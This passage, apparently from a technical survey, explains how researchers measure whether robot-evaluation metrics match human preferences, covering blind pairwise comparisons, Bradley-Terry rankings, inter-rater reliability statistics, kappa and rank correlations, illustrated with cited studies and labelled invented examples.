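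Viewers also can't intervene. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* gives the example of a robot that grabs a stapler instead of a water bottle. A viewer may see it correct the mistake and rate the whole rollout favorably, but a user might have stopped the robot before it could recover.

### Scales, rubrics and bets

A rating can show that two rollouts were both poor, which a choice between them cannot. But one person may give a 70 where another would give a 50, so averages depend partly on who rated which robot. Asking several questions reduces the effect of a careless answer to any one of them, if the questions measure the same thing. The HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) notes that Hoffman reported evidence that his questionnaire was reliable and valid, but did not test its factor structure, which would show whether its items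 measure the same thing. In the retest by Weiss and colleagues, changes in timing often affected responses to only one or two of the eight statements, so an average over all eight could have hidden the effect.

An evaluator can fill in a rubric of yes-or-no questions instead of giving one overall score. Kress-Gazit and colleagues did this for two robot arms that had to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 rollouts, but the rubric showed that it had flipped the pancake every time and usually failed to pick it up afterwards. Rubrics make judgments easier to interpret, but they miss any behavior their designer didn't think to ask about.

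Researchers can also pay participants for good predictions. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, participants bet on whether a robot would succeed. Betting gave them a reason to watch carefully, but the payout depended on whether the study labeled the behavior a success, and participants saw each label as they went. The researchers acknowledge that people may have learned to guess the study's standard instead of applying their own. Bets like these would be the wrong reference for a program that is supposed to match the user's standard.

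### Blind comparisons in RoboArena

In RoboArena, evaluators score, compare and comment on two policies without being told which ones they are. When someone at one of the seven participating universities starts a session, a central server picks the pair at random. The policies run on remote computers, and the evaluator gets only the computers' network addresses, though an experienced evaluator might still recognize a policy by the way it moves. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction, and starts both policies from conditions as similar as possible.

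The evaluators write their own instructions, so they know what they meant better than strangers watching a video would. But they are researchers testing robots in a lab, and they don't need the tasks done. They also have a stake in the project, since each comparison they run earns them a comparison for a policy of their own. Atreya and colleagues did not test how much deliberately misleading answers from evaluators would affect the rankings.

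The progress score reflects the furthest point the robot reached, so a robot that puts a mug on the plate and then knocks it off could keep a high score. Human evaluators can take the accident into account when they state a preference.

Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. In 11% of them, the evaluator preferred a policy that scored the same as or lower than the other. In one case, both robots moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it too early and had to pick it up again. In another, both took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the robot that put it down next to the bowl because this was "the more natural thing to do."

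Not every mismatch was about how the robots did the task. In one pair, neither robot put a cloth on a screwdriver as instructed, but the evaluator preferred the one that left the cloth closer to a banana. The 11% is therefore a rough guide to how often evaluators cared about something besides progress. A program that reproduced the progress scores exactly could agree with the evaluators' preferences in 89% of pairs without detecting anything about how the robots behaved. Pairs in which both robots finish the task would be a much better test of a preference score.

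To check the rankings, Atreya and colleagues had evaluators also run and score the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. They used the ranking by average progress score as the reference. Rankings based on the pairwise preferences matched it better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 standard tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. Part of this advantage arises because the reference uses the same tasks as the pairwise comparisons, while the conventional evaluation uses different ones. Since the reference measures progress, the result shows that preferences can rank policies by progress, but doesn't test whether they capture anything else users want.

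### From choices to a ranking

A list of wins and losses doesn't directly give a ranking when some policies have faced stronger opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard solution, gives each policy $i$ a positive strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

Suppose evaluators prefer policy A to policy B in 20 of 30 comparisons, and B to C in 18 of 30. Strengths of 6 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C reproduce both results, since 6/(6 + 3) is 2/3 and 3/(3 + 2) is 3/5. The model then predicts that evaluators would prefer A to C 75% of the time, since 6/(6 + 2) is 3/4, even if nobody has compared A with C. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 60, 30 and 20 would give the same predictions.

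The prediction depends on the assumption that one number describes each policy. If half of users prefer A because it is fast and the other half prefer B because it is gentle, A and B get equal strengths, as they would if nobody could tell them apart. This averaging is reasonable for a leaderboard, but it hides the differences between users that a preference score is supposed to reflect.

Task difficulty causes a similar problem. If a task is so hard that every policy fails, or so easy that they all succeed, the choice between them reveals little about their strengths. Atreya and colleagues therefore extend the model with hidden categories of task, each with its own difficulty, and let policies be better or worse at particular categories. They estimate the categories and their effects from the preferences alone. This version matched their reference ranking best, but with the default of 60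 categories it has more than 500 parameters for 612 comparisons, so it relies on penalties that keep many of them small.

Another decision is what to do when an evaluator sees no difference. In two invented sets of 100 comparisons, dropping the ties makes very different results look the same:

| | A preferred | B preferred | Tie | A's win rate without ties | A's win rate with ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
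| First set | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Second set | 8 | 2 | 90 | 80% | 53% |

Without the ties, A's fitted strength is four times B's in both sets. But evaluators in the second set usually had no preference, so a metric that gave A and B almost the same score would be right, yet would look wrong against the fitted strengths. Forcing evaluators to choose doesn't solve this. If they picked at random whenever they saw no difference, the second set would split about 53 to 47, and so would a set in which people had strong but opposing preferences.

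Atreya and colleagues describe the preference as a two-way choice in the main text of their paper, but the ranking method in their appendix treats a tie as a third outcome and estimates how common ties are. A recorded tie is ambiguous because it could mean that both robots placed the mug carefully or that both dropped it. RoboArena's progress scores help distinguish these cases.

### Accepted, rejected and unmarked

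A pairwise choice also cannot show that a user would be happy with several different behaviors. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in everyday situations at home. The benchmark has 210 situations, which participants read as text, and 18 possible behaviors, including offering comfort, keeping someone company quietly and going to charge. Each participant answered 40 questions. For each one, they could mark feasible behaviors as appropriate or inappropriate or leave them unmarked, and they chose the one they would most want.

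In one situation, the robot is low on battery and has a task in about 25 minutes that involves movement. Of 17 respondents, 14 considered charging appropriate, two considered it inappropriate, and one left it unmarked. Twelve considered quiet company appropriate, but only one chose it as the best option. A robot that quietly kept them company would therefore be doing something most respondents found acceptable, but it would almost always miss their first choice.

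Xu and colleagues used the 3,830 answers with a valid first choice to score several simple ways of choosing a behavior. One ranks behaviors by how popular they were in other situations. Two others use votes from language models, which answered the same questions while playing 16 personalities. The unmarked column is 100% minus the accepted and rejected shares.

| Way of choosing | Matches first choice | Accepted | Rejected | Unmarked |
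|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.3% | 48.4% | 37.3% | 14.3% |
| Most popular in other situations | 15.4% | 40.2% | 44.7% | 15.1% |
| Votes from one model, GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Votes from seven models | 39.8% | 82.2% | 12.0% | 5.8% |

People accepted 48.4% of the random choices and left another 14.3% unmarked, perhaps because they were indifferent or hadn't thought about them. Counting unmarked behaviors as acceptable would raise the random method's score by about 14 percentage points, to 62.7%, but the seven-model vote's score by only six, which would make the gap between good and bad methods look smaller. Measuring only how often a method matches people's first choices isn't enough either, because the popularity method matches them more often than random selection does but also picks more behaviors that people explicitly don't want.

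The first-choice figures look low partly because people want different things. On average, the most popular behavior in a situation was the first choice of only 51.5% of respondents. A program that gave everyone the same behavior in a given situation could match at most 49.1% of the 3,830 first choices, so 41.0% is fairly good. Doing better than 49.1% would require predicting individual preferences. The models' simulated personalities are a poor substitute for asking people because they produced less variety. For the same number of answers, people chose an average of 4.68 different behaviors per situation, compared with 2.06 to 3.46 for the individual models.

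These labels can be reused to score any robot that picks from the same list. But participants never saw a robot act, so they judged only what it should do, not how well it did it. Someone who approves of "offer comfort" may change their mind if the robot approaches quickly and offers comfort loudly.

Xu and colleagues also repeated one situation in each questionnaire. Of the 99 participants with usable records, 43 made the same first choice both times and 56 made a different one. A single repeat can't show whether those 56 were inattentive, had changed their minds or liked two behaviors about equally.

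## How much raters disagree, and what limit that sets

In InterSocialBench, more than half of the people changed their answers to a repeated question, and no program can match both answers. Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one person judges the same rollouts on separate occasions. Like inter-rater reliability, it limits how well a metric can agree with human judgment, and researchers can estimate both limits from the ratings.

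### What one rating is worth

To test SPECTRA, a metric of how precisely robots position objects, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, asked 15 people to score 105 simulated rollouts from 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect). The rollouts came from three policies and seven tasks, and 81 of them succeeded. Genua and colleagues measured the raters' reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the rollouts. They used a version whose underlying model appears in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*:

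$$x_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the rating that person $j$ gives rollout $i$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is how much better or worse than average the rollout is, $r_j$ is how generous the rater is, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. If $\sigma_s^2$, $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the last three terms, the reliability of a single rating is

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

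The 2 refers to this model, in which a sample of raters all judge the same rollouts, and the 1 means the figure describes one person's rating.

ICC(2,1) treats differences in generosity as disagreement. If one rater gives three rollouts 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, they agree about which is better and by how much, but ICC(2,1) is only 0.67. A "consistency" ICC ignores the constant gap and equals 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a difference between them reveals this kind of bias.

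In the SPECTRA study, ICC(2,1) was 0.82 over all rollouts but 0.58 among the successful ones. The ICC could be lower among successes even if people judged them just as carefully, because failures and successes are easy to tell apart, and including both makes the rollouts differ more, which raises the ICC. If raters disagreed by the same amount in both sets, the variance in quality among the successes would be about 30% of the variance in the full set. The lower figure is the relevant one for preference satisfaction, since a success rate already separates successes from failures.

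### Averaging over raters

Averaging the ratings of $k$ people leaves the differences between rollouts intact but divides the variance of independent errors by $k$. If one rating has reliability $r$, then $r$ is the share of its variance that comes from the rollouts and $1-r$ is the rest. The reliability of the average is therefore

$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which here gives ICC(2,k), the reliability of the mean of $k$ raters' scores. For successful rollouts, a single-rater reliability of 0.58 with 15 raters gives (15 × 0.58)/(1 + 14 × 0.58), or 0.95. For all rollouts, 0.82 becomes 0.99. Both results match the values that Genua and colleagues report.

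The formula can also show when to stop recruiting raters. *BOT-Scale* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had eight people rate 800 simulated rollouts and calculated that a ninth rater would raise reliability by only 0.003.

The Spearman-Brown formula can convert the reliability of several raters' average score into the reliability of a single rater, which makes studies with different numbers of raters comparable. Xue and colleagues report an average ICC(2,8) of 0.951, which is well above the 0.82 from Genua and colleagues but corresponds to about 0.71 for one rater. The comparison is still rough, because Xue and colleagues calculated the ICC separately for each task, whereas Genua and colleagues pooled seven tasks.

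### Krippendorff's alpha

An ICC is awkward to calculate when some people skip some rollouts. Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing ratings, which is one reason that *RoboFAC* (2025), a study of robot failures, uses it. The definition is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between ratings of the same rollout, and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if the ratings had nothing to do with the rollouts. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For numerical ratings, a common measure of disagreement is the squared difference, as in this invented example:

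| Rollout | First rater | Second rater | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D (failed) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same rollout is 0.5. Across all pairs of the eight ratings, it is 4.57, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/4.57, or 0.89. Without the failed rollout, the two averages become 0.67 and 2.13, and alpha falls to 0.69, although the remaining scores are unchanged.

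Genua and colleagues found the same pattern, with an alpha of 0.76 for all rollouts and 0.52 for successes. They used an ordinal version of alpha, which takes into account the order of the scores but not the numerical distances between them. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), a study of automatic braking in cars, gives the usual standard, which treats values above 0.80 as strong and values from 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable. The 0.52 for successes is below the acceptable range. But alpha, like ICC(2,1), describes the reliability of individual ratings, and the average of 15 ratings can still be a good reference.

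### How high a perfect metric could score

Suppose that a metric reproduces $s_i$, the raters' shared view of each rollout, exactly. Its covariance with one person's rating is $\sigma_s^2$, because nothing else in the rating is related to it. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}} = \sqrt{\text{ICC}(2,1)}$$

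Statisticians call this loss of correlation attenuation. The table applies it to the successful rollouts in the SPECTRA study.

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation of a perfect metric with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

SPECTRA's correlation with the 15-person average was 0.61 among successes, so rater error explains very little of its shortfall. Against one typical rater, the same metric would have scored about 0.48. These calculations are approximate because the formula describes ordinary correlations, but the study used rank correlations. The limit for a single rater is also slightly too low if that person scores every rollout, since consistent harshness doesn't affect a correlation.

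A perfect metric would correlate with one rater at 0.76, while two raters would correlate with each other at only about 0.58 because both make errors. A metric that matches the agreement between two raters can therefore still be well short of perfect, and a higher correlation is not in itself a reason to suspect a problem.

### Yes-or-no judgments

The same reasoning applies when people judge only whether a rollout succeeded or which of two is better. Suppose two raters each give the underlying right answer with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 80% of the time, then

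$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.8$$

which gives $a$ ≈ 0.89. A program that was always right would match each rater only 89% of the time.

In *PROVE* (2026), which evaluates mobile robots that handle objects, a second annotator matched the first on 95.4% of 1,000 rollouts. By this calculation, a perfect program would match the first annotator about 97.6% of the time. PROVE's automatic check matched the benchmark's human labels on 96.83% of rollouts, so those labels leave little room to show further improvement.

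In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), two people labeled AI-generated videos of a surgical robot handling a needle and thread. Blurred edges around small objects sometimes made it unclear whether the robot had succeeded. The raters' agreement, measured by ICC(2,1), was 0.811. If half the videos showed successes, the raters would have agreed on about 91% of the videos, and a perfect classifier would match each rater about 95% of the time.

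A majority vote among three annotators reduces the effect of individual errors, much as averaging does. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators chose the better of two rollouts and were unanimous on 78.5% of 200 pairs from LIBERO. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, each annotator was right about 92% of the time and the majority about 98%. However, 67 of the pairs contrasted a success with a failure. If the annotators were unanimous on all of those, they were unanimous on only 68% of the others, so the majority is probably less reliable when both rollouts have the same outcome.

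All of these calculations depend on the raters' errors being independent. If the camera angle hides a slipped grip from every rater, they can all agree and be wrong. Adding more raters would then raise the apparent reliability without making their average rating more accurate.

### What makes raters agree

Precise criteria greatly help raters agree. In *EndoRSI* (2026), which tests endoscopic robots, the outcome recorded during each trial matched an outside evaluator's judgment in all 546 scored videos. More surprisingly, two engineers in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 when grading 908 successful rollouts as high, medium or low quality. They had a written definition of each grade for each task. On one task, a medium-quality rollout could include at most one drop or collision.

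In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts used a shared rubric to score real robots from 1 to 10, and their agreement, measured by ICC(2,1), was 0.88. The experts also knew whether each task had succeeded, and the sample included failures. Both would tend to raise the ICC. Raters who feel differently about speed may also give identical scores if the rubric doesn't mention it.

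Raters agree less on how bad a failure is than on whether there is one. Annotators in *RoboGaze* (2026) marked problems in 914 model-generated robot videos, with two independent passes over each. They reached a kappa of 0.74 on whether a failure was present, but an alpha of 0.58 on its severity. Alpha for severity was 0.61 in videos of up to 15 seconds and 0.46 in those longer than 80 seconds. Household tasks can easily last longer than that, so agreement measured on short clips may overstate agreement on them.

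### Error or a difference in taste

ICC(2,1) treats all disagreement as error. But if one user likes the mug close by and another wants it well away from the laptop, neither is making a mistake. The model therefore needs another term:

$$x_{ijo} = \mu + s_i + r_j + t_{ij} + e_{ijo}$$

Here $t_{ij}$ is person $j$'s particular taste for rollout $i$, and $e_{ijo}$ is the error on occasion $o$. When each person rates each rollout once, taste and error cannot be separated, so we don't know how much of the disagreement about SPECTRA's successful rollouts was taste. Repeated ratings separate them, because taste should persist while error changes. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* uses a model of this kind to study people's responses to images.

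Research on faces shows how much the balance between shared and personal opinion can vary. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, and the gap between them mostly reflects stable personal opinion. By the square-root rule, a perfect score that was the same for everyone would correlate with one person's dominance ratings at about 0.61, while a perfect score for that person would reach 0.79.

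Preferences between two options can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and agreed with their earlier choices 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had originally found one answer much better and 59% when slightly better. Leaving ties aside, 68% agreement implies that a program that always predicted each person's underlying preference would match any one of their choices about 80% of the time.

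How researchers repeat a question affects what they can learn from it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes three ways:

- Asking the identical question later can reveal that someone has no real opinion, if their answers agree no more often than chance.
- Swapping the order of the two options can reveal careless answering.
- Changing the wording can reveal a preference that the person forms in response to the question.

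Robot evaluations rarely check whether an annotator gives consistent answers when repeating a task. In *RoboInF* (2026), an annotator marked the moments of contact in 16 robot executions again after at least a day, and the two sets of marks differed by an average of 0.052 seconds. This is good evidence that the annotator could locate an event consistently, but the task didn't involve judging preferences.

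### When averaging gives the wrong answer

In this invented example, Ana wants her mug within reach and Ben wants his away from the laptop. Both rate three placements from 1 to 5 on two days.

| Where the robot puts the mug | Ana, Monday | Ana, Friday | Ben, Monday | Ben, Friday | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the laptop | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Middle of the desk | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
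| Far end of the desk | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Averaging each person's two ratings is sensible because it smooths out small changes between days. Ana's averages are 4.5, 3.5 and 1.5, which still show her clear preference for the laptop side. Ben's are the same numbers in reverse. Averaging the two people together gives the middle of the desk the highest score, although it is neither person's favorite. That might be a good compromise if they share a desk, but a metric for Ana's own robot could match the overall average perfectly and still score the wrong placement highest.

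A highly reliable average rating can still describe many individual raters badly. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings of images from random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, but individual participants correlated with one another at only about 0.40. These figures are compatible because, by the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of 0.40 between individuals implies a correlation of 0.976 between averages of about 60 people.

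Removing unusual raters can also hide real differences in taste. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) excluded eight raters for contradicting themselves and six more for departing from the average opinion. Those six may have been careless, or they may have consistently wanted something different from a robot.

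### Validating a metric for one user

*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement between people as differences in taste and uses repeated questions to measure error. Ten participants viewed 1,800 scenes and chose the robot actions they preferred from five options for each scene, and they could choose more than one. The researchers scored models on how well they predicted each person's choices. Without information about the participants, Qwen3.5-27B scored 64% overall and between 56% and 72% for individual participants. The researchers chose these ten people from a group of 20 because their questionnaire answers differed most, so ordinary users might vary less.

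Each participant also answered 20 of the questions twice, and Zhang and colleagues gave more consistent participants more weight in the overall score. A participant's weight is the share of their decisions to select or leave an action that stayed the same. This penalizes random answers only mildly. Participants selected an average of 2.24 of the five actions, and someone who picked that many at random would repeat about half of these decisions by chance, and so get about half the weight of someone who was perfectly consistent.

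The same design could test a preference score, but participants would have to rate rollouts instead of written actions. The rollouts should differ in ways that users disagree about, such as where the mug ends up. Participants should rate some rollouts again days later, because after only a few minutes they may remember their scores. These repeat ratings would show how well a perfect personal metric could do for each user.

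Each person would also have to rate many rollouts. If a metric correlates at 0.7 with one user's ratings of 30 rollouts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.85. With 100 rollouts, it is still 0.58 to 0.79. Other users' ratings can't substitute for more of this user's own unless we assume they share the same taste, but they are useful as a control. If a metric set up for Ana predicts Ben's ratings just as well as hers, it is probably measuring something they both like and missing what is particular to Ana.

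The results should then appear user by user. A metric that correlates at 0.9 with eight people's ratings and at −0.1 with two people's has the same average, 0.7, as one that correlates at 0.7 with all ten. Only the individual figures show that the first metric is useless for two users.

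## Calculating agreement between a metric and its raters

In this invented example, a handle check and a person each judged 100 rollouts on whether the robot picked up a mug as asked.

| | Person: yes | Person: no |
|---|---|---|
| Metric: yes | 70 | 10 |
| Metric: no | 10 | 10 |

The metric and the person agree on 80 of the 100 rollouts. But the person accepted 80 of them, so a program that always answered "yes" would also agree 80% of the time. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) describes a case from 1884, when John Finley's tornado forecasts were 96.6% correct. His critics worked out that he could have reached 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado.

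Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the metric gave the same number of "yes" answers but assigned them at random. In the example, the metric and the person each say "yes" 80% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. The program that always answers "yes" has a kappa of 0.

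Kappa is hard to compare across benchmarks because it depends on the share of rollouts people accept. Suppose a metric judges 90% of the acceptable rollouts correctly and 90% of the unacceptable ones. If people accept half of all rollouts, its kappa is 0.80. If they accept 95%, perhaps because the robots have improved, its kappa falls to 0.43 even though its error rates haven't changed.

### False approvals and false rejections

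A false approval is a rollout that the metric accepts and people reject, and a false rejection is the reverse. The example has ten of each, but their rates differ. The metric approved half of the 20 rollouts that the person rejected, but rejected only an eighth of the 80 that the person accepted. If the check is meant to catch robots that ignore the handle, missing half of them is a serious fault.

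How much harm each error does depends on how researchers use the score. When they use it to select training examples, a false rejection wastes a good rollout, which they can replace with more robot time. A false approval is worse, because the next policy learns from it. False approvals are also worse when the score serves as a training reward, and Tian and colleagues treat false positives as the more harmful errors in embodied reward models. False rejections can do harm too, for instance if a reward penalizes good left-handed grips until the policy stops producing them.

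If a false approval does five times as much harm as a false rejection, the errors in the table do 10 × 5 + 10, or 60, units of harm. A stricter version of the check might make 3 false approvals and 25 false rejections, which do only 40 units. Its raw agreement is lower, at 72%, and its kappa is still 0.38. Neither figure gives a reason to choose the stricter check, so researchers should publish all four counts.

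### Scores, ranks and pairs

For graded scores, the most common measure is Pearson's correlation, $r$, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. It doesn't detect a constant error. If three policies satisfy users in 30%, 50% and 70% of rollouts and the metric gives 50%, 70% and 90%, $r$ is still 1. Zbinden and colleagues therefore also report the mean bias error, the average of predicted rate minus real rate, which is 20 percentage points in this example. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a mean bias error of zero doesn't guarantee that the individual rates are right.

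Often only the order of the scores matters. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. Without ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks.

Deng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World*, use Spearman's correlation to check RBench, a benchmark for models that generate robot videos from an image and an instruction. Thirty people compared videos side by side, and a model earned 5 points for a win, 3 for a tie and 1 for a loss. Four of the ten models compared had the same rank in the human results and in RBench, while the other six formed three neighboring pairs whose order was reversed. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 36/990, or 0.96. This is evidence about judging generated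 video, since no real robot carried out the tasks.

Kendall's tau instead counts pairs of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, of which RBench ordered 42 as people did and 3 the other way, so tau is (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87. This figure and the 0.96 describe the same two rankings, so the lower value does not mean weaker agreement.

Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau both ignore how much better one item is than another. People scored DreamGen only 0.002 above LongCat-Video, but CogVideoX-5B 0.087 above LTX-Video. RBench ranked both pairs in the opposite order, and the two reversals reduce each coefficient equally.

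Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret, because it is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the human order. Tian and colleagues compare rollouts only within the same task and combine the tasks as follows:

$$A = 1 - \frac{\sum_c |P_c|\, D_c}{\sum_c |P_c|}$$

$P_c$ is the set of rollout pairs in task $c$ that people scored differently, $|P_c|$ is the number of those pairs, and $D_c$ is the share of them that the metric reverses or ties. Suppose a metric gets 1 of 10 pairs wrong on a mug task and 2 of 3 wrong on a pouring task. Its overall accuracy is 1 − 3/13, or 77%, even though it does worse than guessing on pouring. The average of the two tasks' accuracies is 62%. The formula gives more weight to tasks with more pairs, so overall accuracy can be high when the metric does badly on a task with few pairs, and results for each task show whether this has happened.

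Tian and colleagues derive the human ranking from RoboArena's scores, which run from 0 to 100. A pair that differs by one point therefore counts as much as a pair with one complete failure and one complete success, even if the evaluator would barely notice the one-point difference.

### Ties and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Many metrics give the same score to different rollouts. Kendall's tau-b adjusts for such ties, and Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use it to check whether a reward function reflects human preferences. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes pairs of behaviors that a person has compared and checks which one earns more total reward:

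$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties.

In one example, a car can drive safely for a reward of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. It can also take a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing, for an average reward of 4. The reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, while a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A reward function whose only mistake was to rank staying parked above driving safely would also get 0.67, although it would make the car useless rather than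 dangerous.

The coefficient seems to help people choose reward functions. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for a simulated agent that had to find food and water. Participants chose the one that trained the better agent 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient, compared with 65% when they could not. However, the study took its "expert" preferences from the task's own evaluation score, not from a person.

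Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used real human judgments in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. One author labeled 148 pairs of video clips from a simulated moon landing. Practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function. Agents trained on the tuned reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of rollouts when the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when they had not. The size of this effect is very uncertain because one group had six people and the other had five.

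Studies differ on how many comparisons the coefficient needs. In the food-and-water task, coefficients from a ranking of 12 behaviors (66 pairs) correlated highly with those from 1,200 behaviors. In a racing game, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient predicted a vision-language model's later preferences well above chance only after about 100 comparisons. With only 15 comparisons and no ties, a single changed answer moves the coefficient by 0.13, so small differences between reward functions' coefficients mean little.

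### How pooling flatters a metric

Suppose a person ranks ten rollouts from 1 to 10, where the first five succeeded and the rest failed. The metric records only whether each rollout succeeded, so the successes tie at an average rank of 3 and the failures at 8. Its Spearman correlation with the person's ranking is 0.87, even though the metric does not show which success was best.

Kendall's tau-b for the same data is 0.75. The flag correctly orders the 25 pairs that combine a success with a failure, and ties the other 20. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 56% if ties count as errors and 100% if they are dropped.

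Genua and colleagues sensibly report the Spearman correlation between their SPECTRA metric and human ratings both for all rollouts (0.81) and for successful ones alone (0.61). If people had rated all 81 successes above all 24 failures, and given no two rollouts the same rating, a metric that recorded only success or failure would have had a correlation of 0.73. The 0.81 is therefore only modest evidence that SPECTRA detects how precisely a robot did the task, and the 0.61 is much better evidence.

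Combining tasks of different difficulty can be just as misleading. In this invented example, three policies attempt an easy task and a hard one.

| Policy | Easy task: people | Easy task: metric | Hard task: people | Hard task: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 90 | 10 | 30 |

Pearson's correlation over all six pairs of scores is 0.86 because the metric's scores reflect which task is easier. But the metric reverses the raters' ranking of the policies on both tasks, so its pairwise accuracy within tasks is zero.

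Pooling results across tasks provides more data points, which is why *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for transferring skills from people to robots, calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. It separately checks the order of the methods within each task. Viola found that task difficulty could account for the whole correlation in one published case, where a rule-based checker for web agents had a correlation of 0.93 with human judgments. A program that used only each task's average success rate would have had a correlation at least as high.

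### Policies and individual rollouts

Very high correlations are often calculated from averages over whole policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HF-WM, a model that generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to. It was tested on six policies from RoboArena, with the same 90 sessions for each. HF-WM generated a video from the first image and the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judged the video as a success or a failure. Across the six policies, the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with those from human labels of the real rollouts, and the two rates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

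This is strong evidence that the system can estimate these policies' success rates, though the study didn't test preference satisfaction. It is weaker evidence about individual rollouts. Tu and colleagues show examples where the verdicts disagree but don't report how often this happens, which can't be worked out from the rates alone. In the following invented example, each policy has 100 rollouts.

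| Policy | People accept | Metric accepts | Both accept | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 65 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The metric reproduces every policy's acceptance rate exactly, so its policy-level correlation is 1 and its bias is zero. But it mislabels 110 of the 300 rollouts, and its kappa is only 0.24. The errors cancel out because each policy has as many false approvals as false rejections. A metric like this could be used to rank policies on a leaderboard, but it would be very unreliable for picking training examples.

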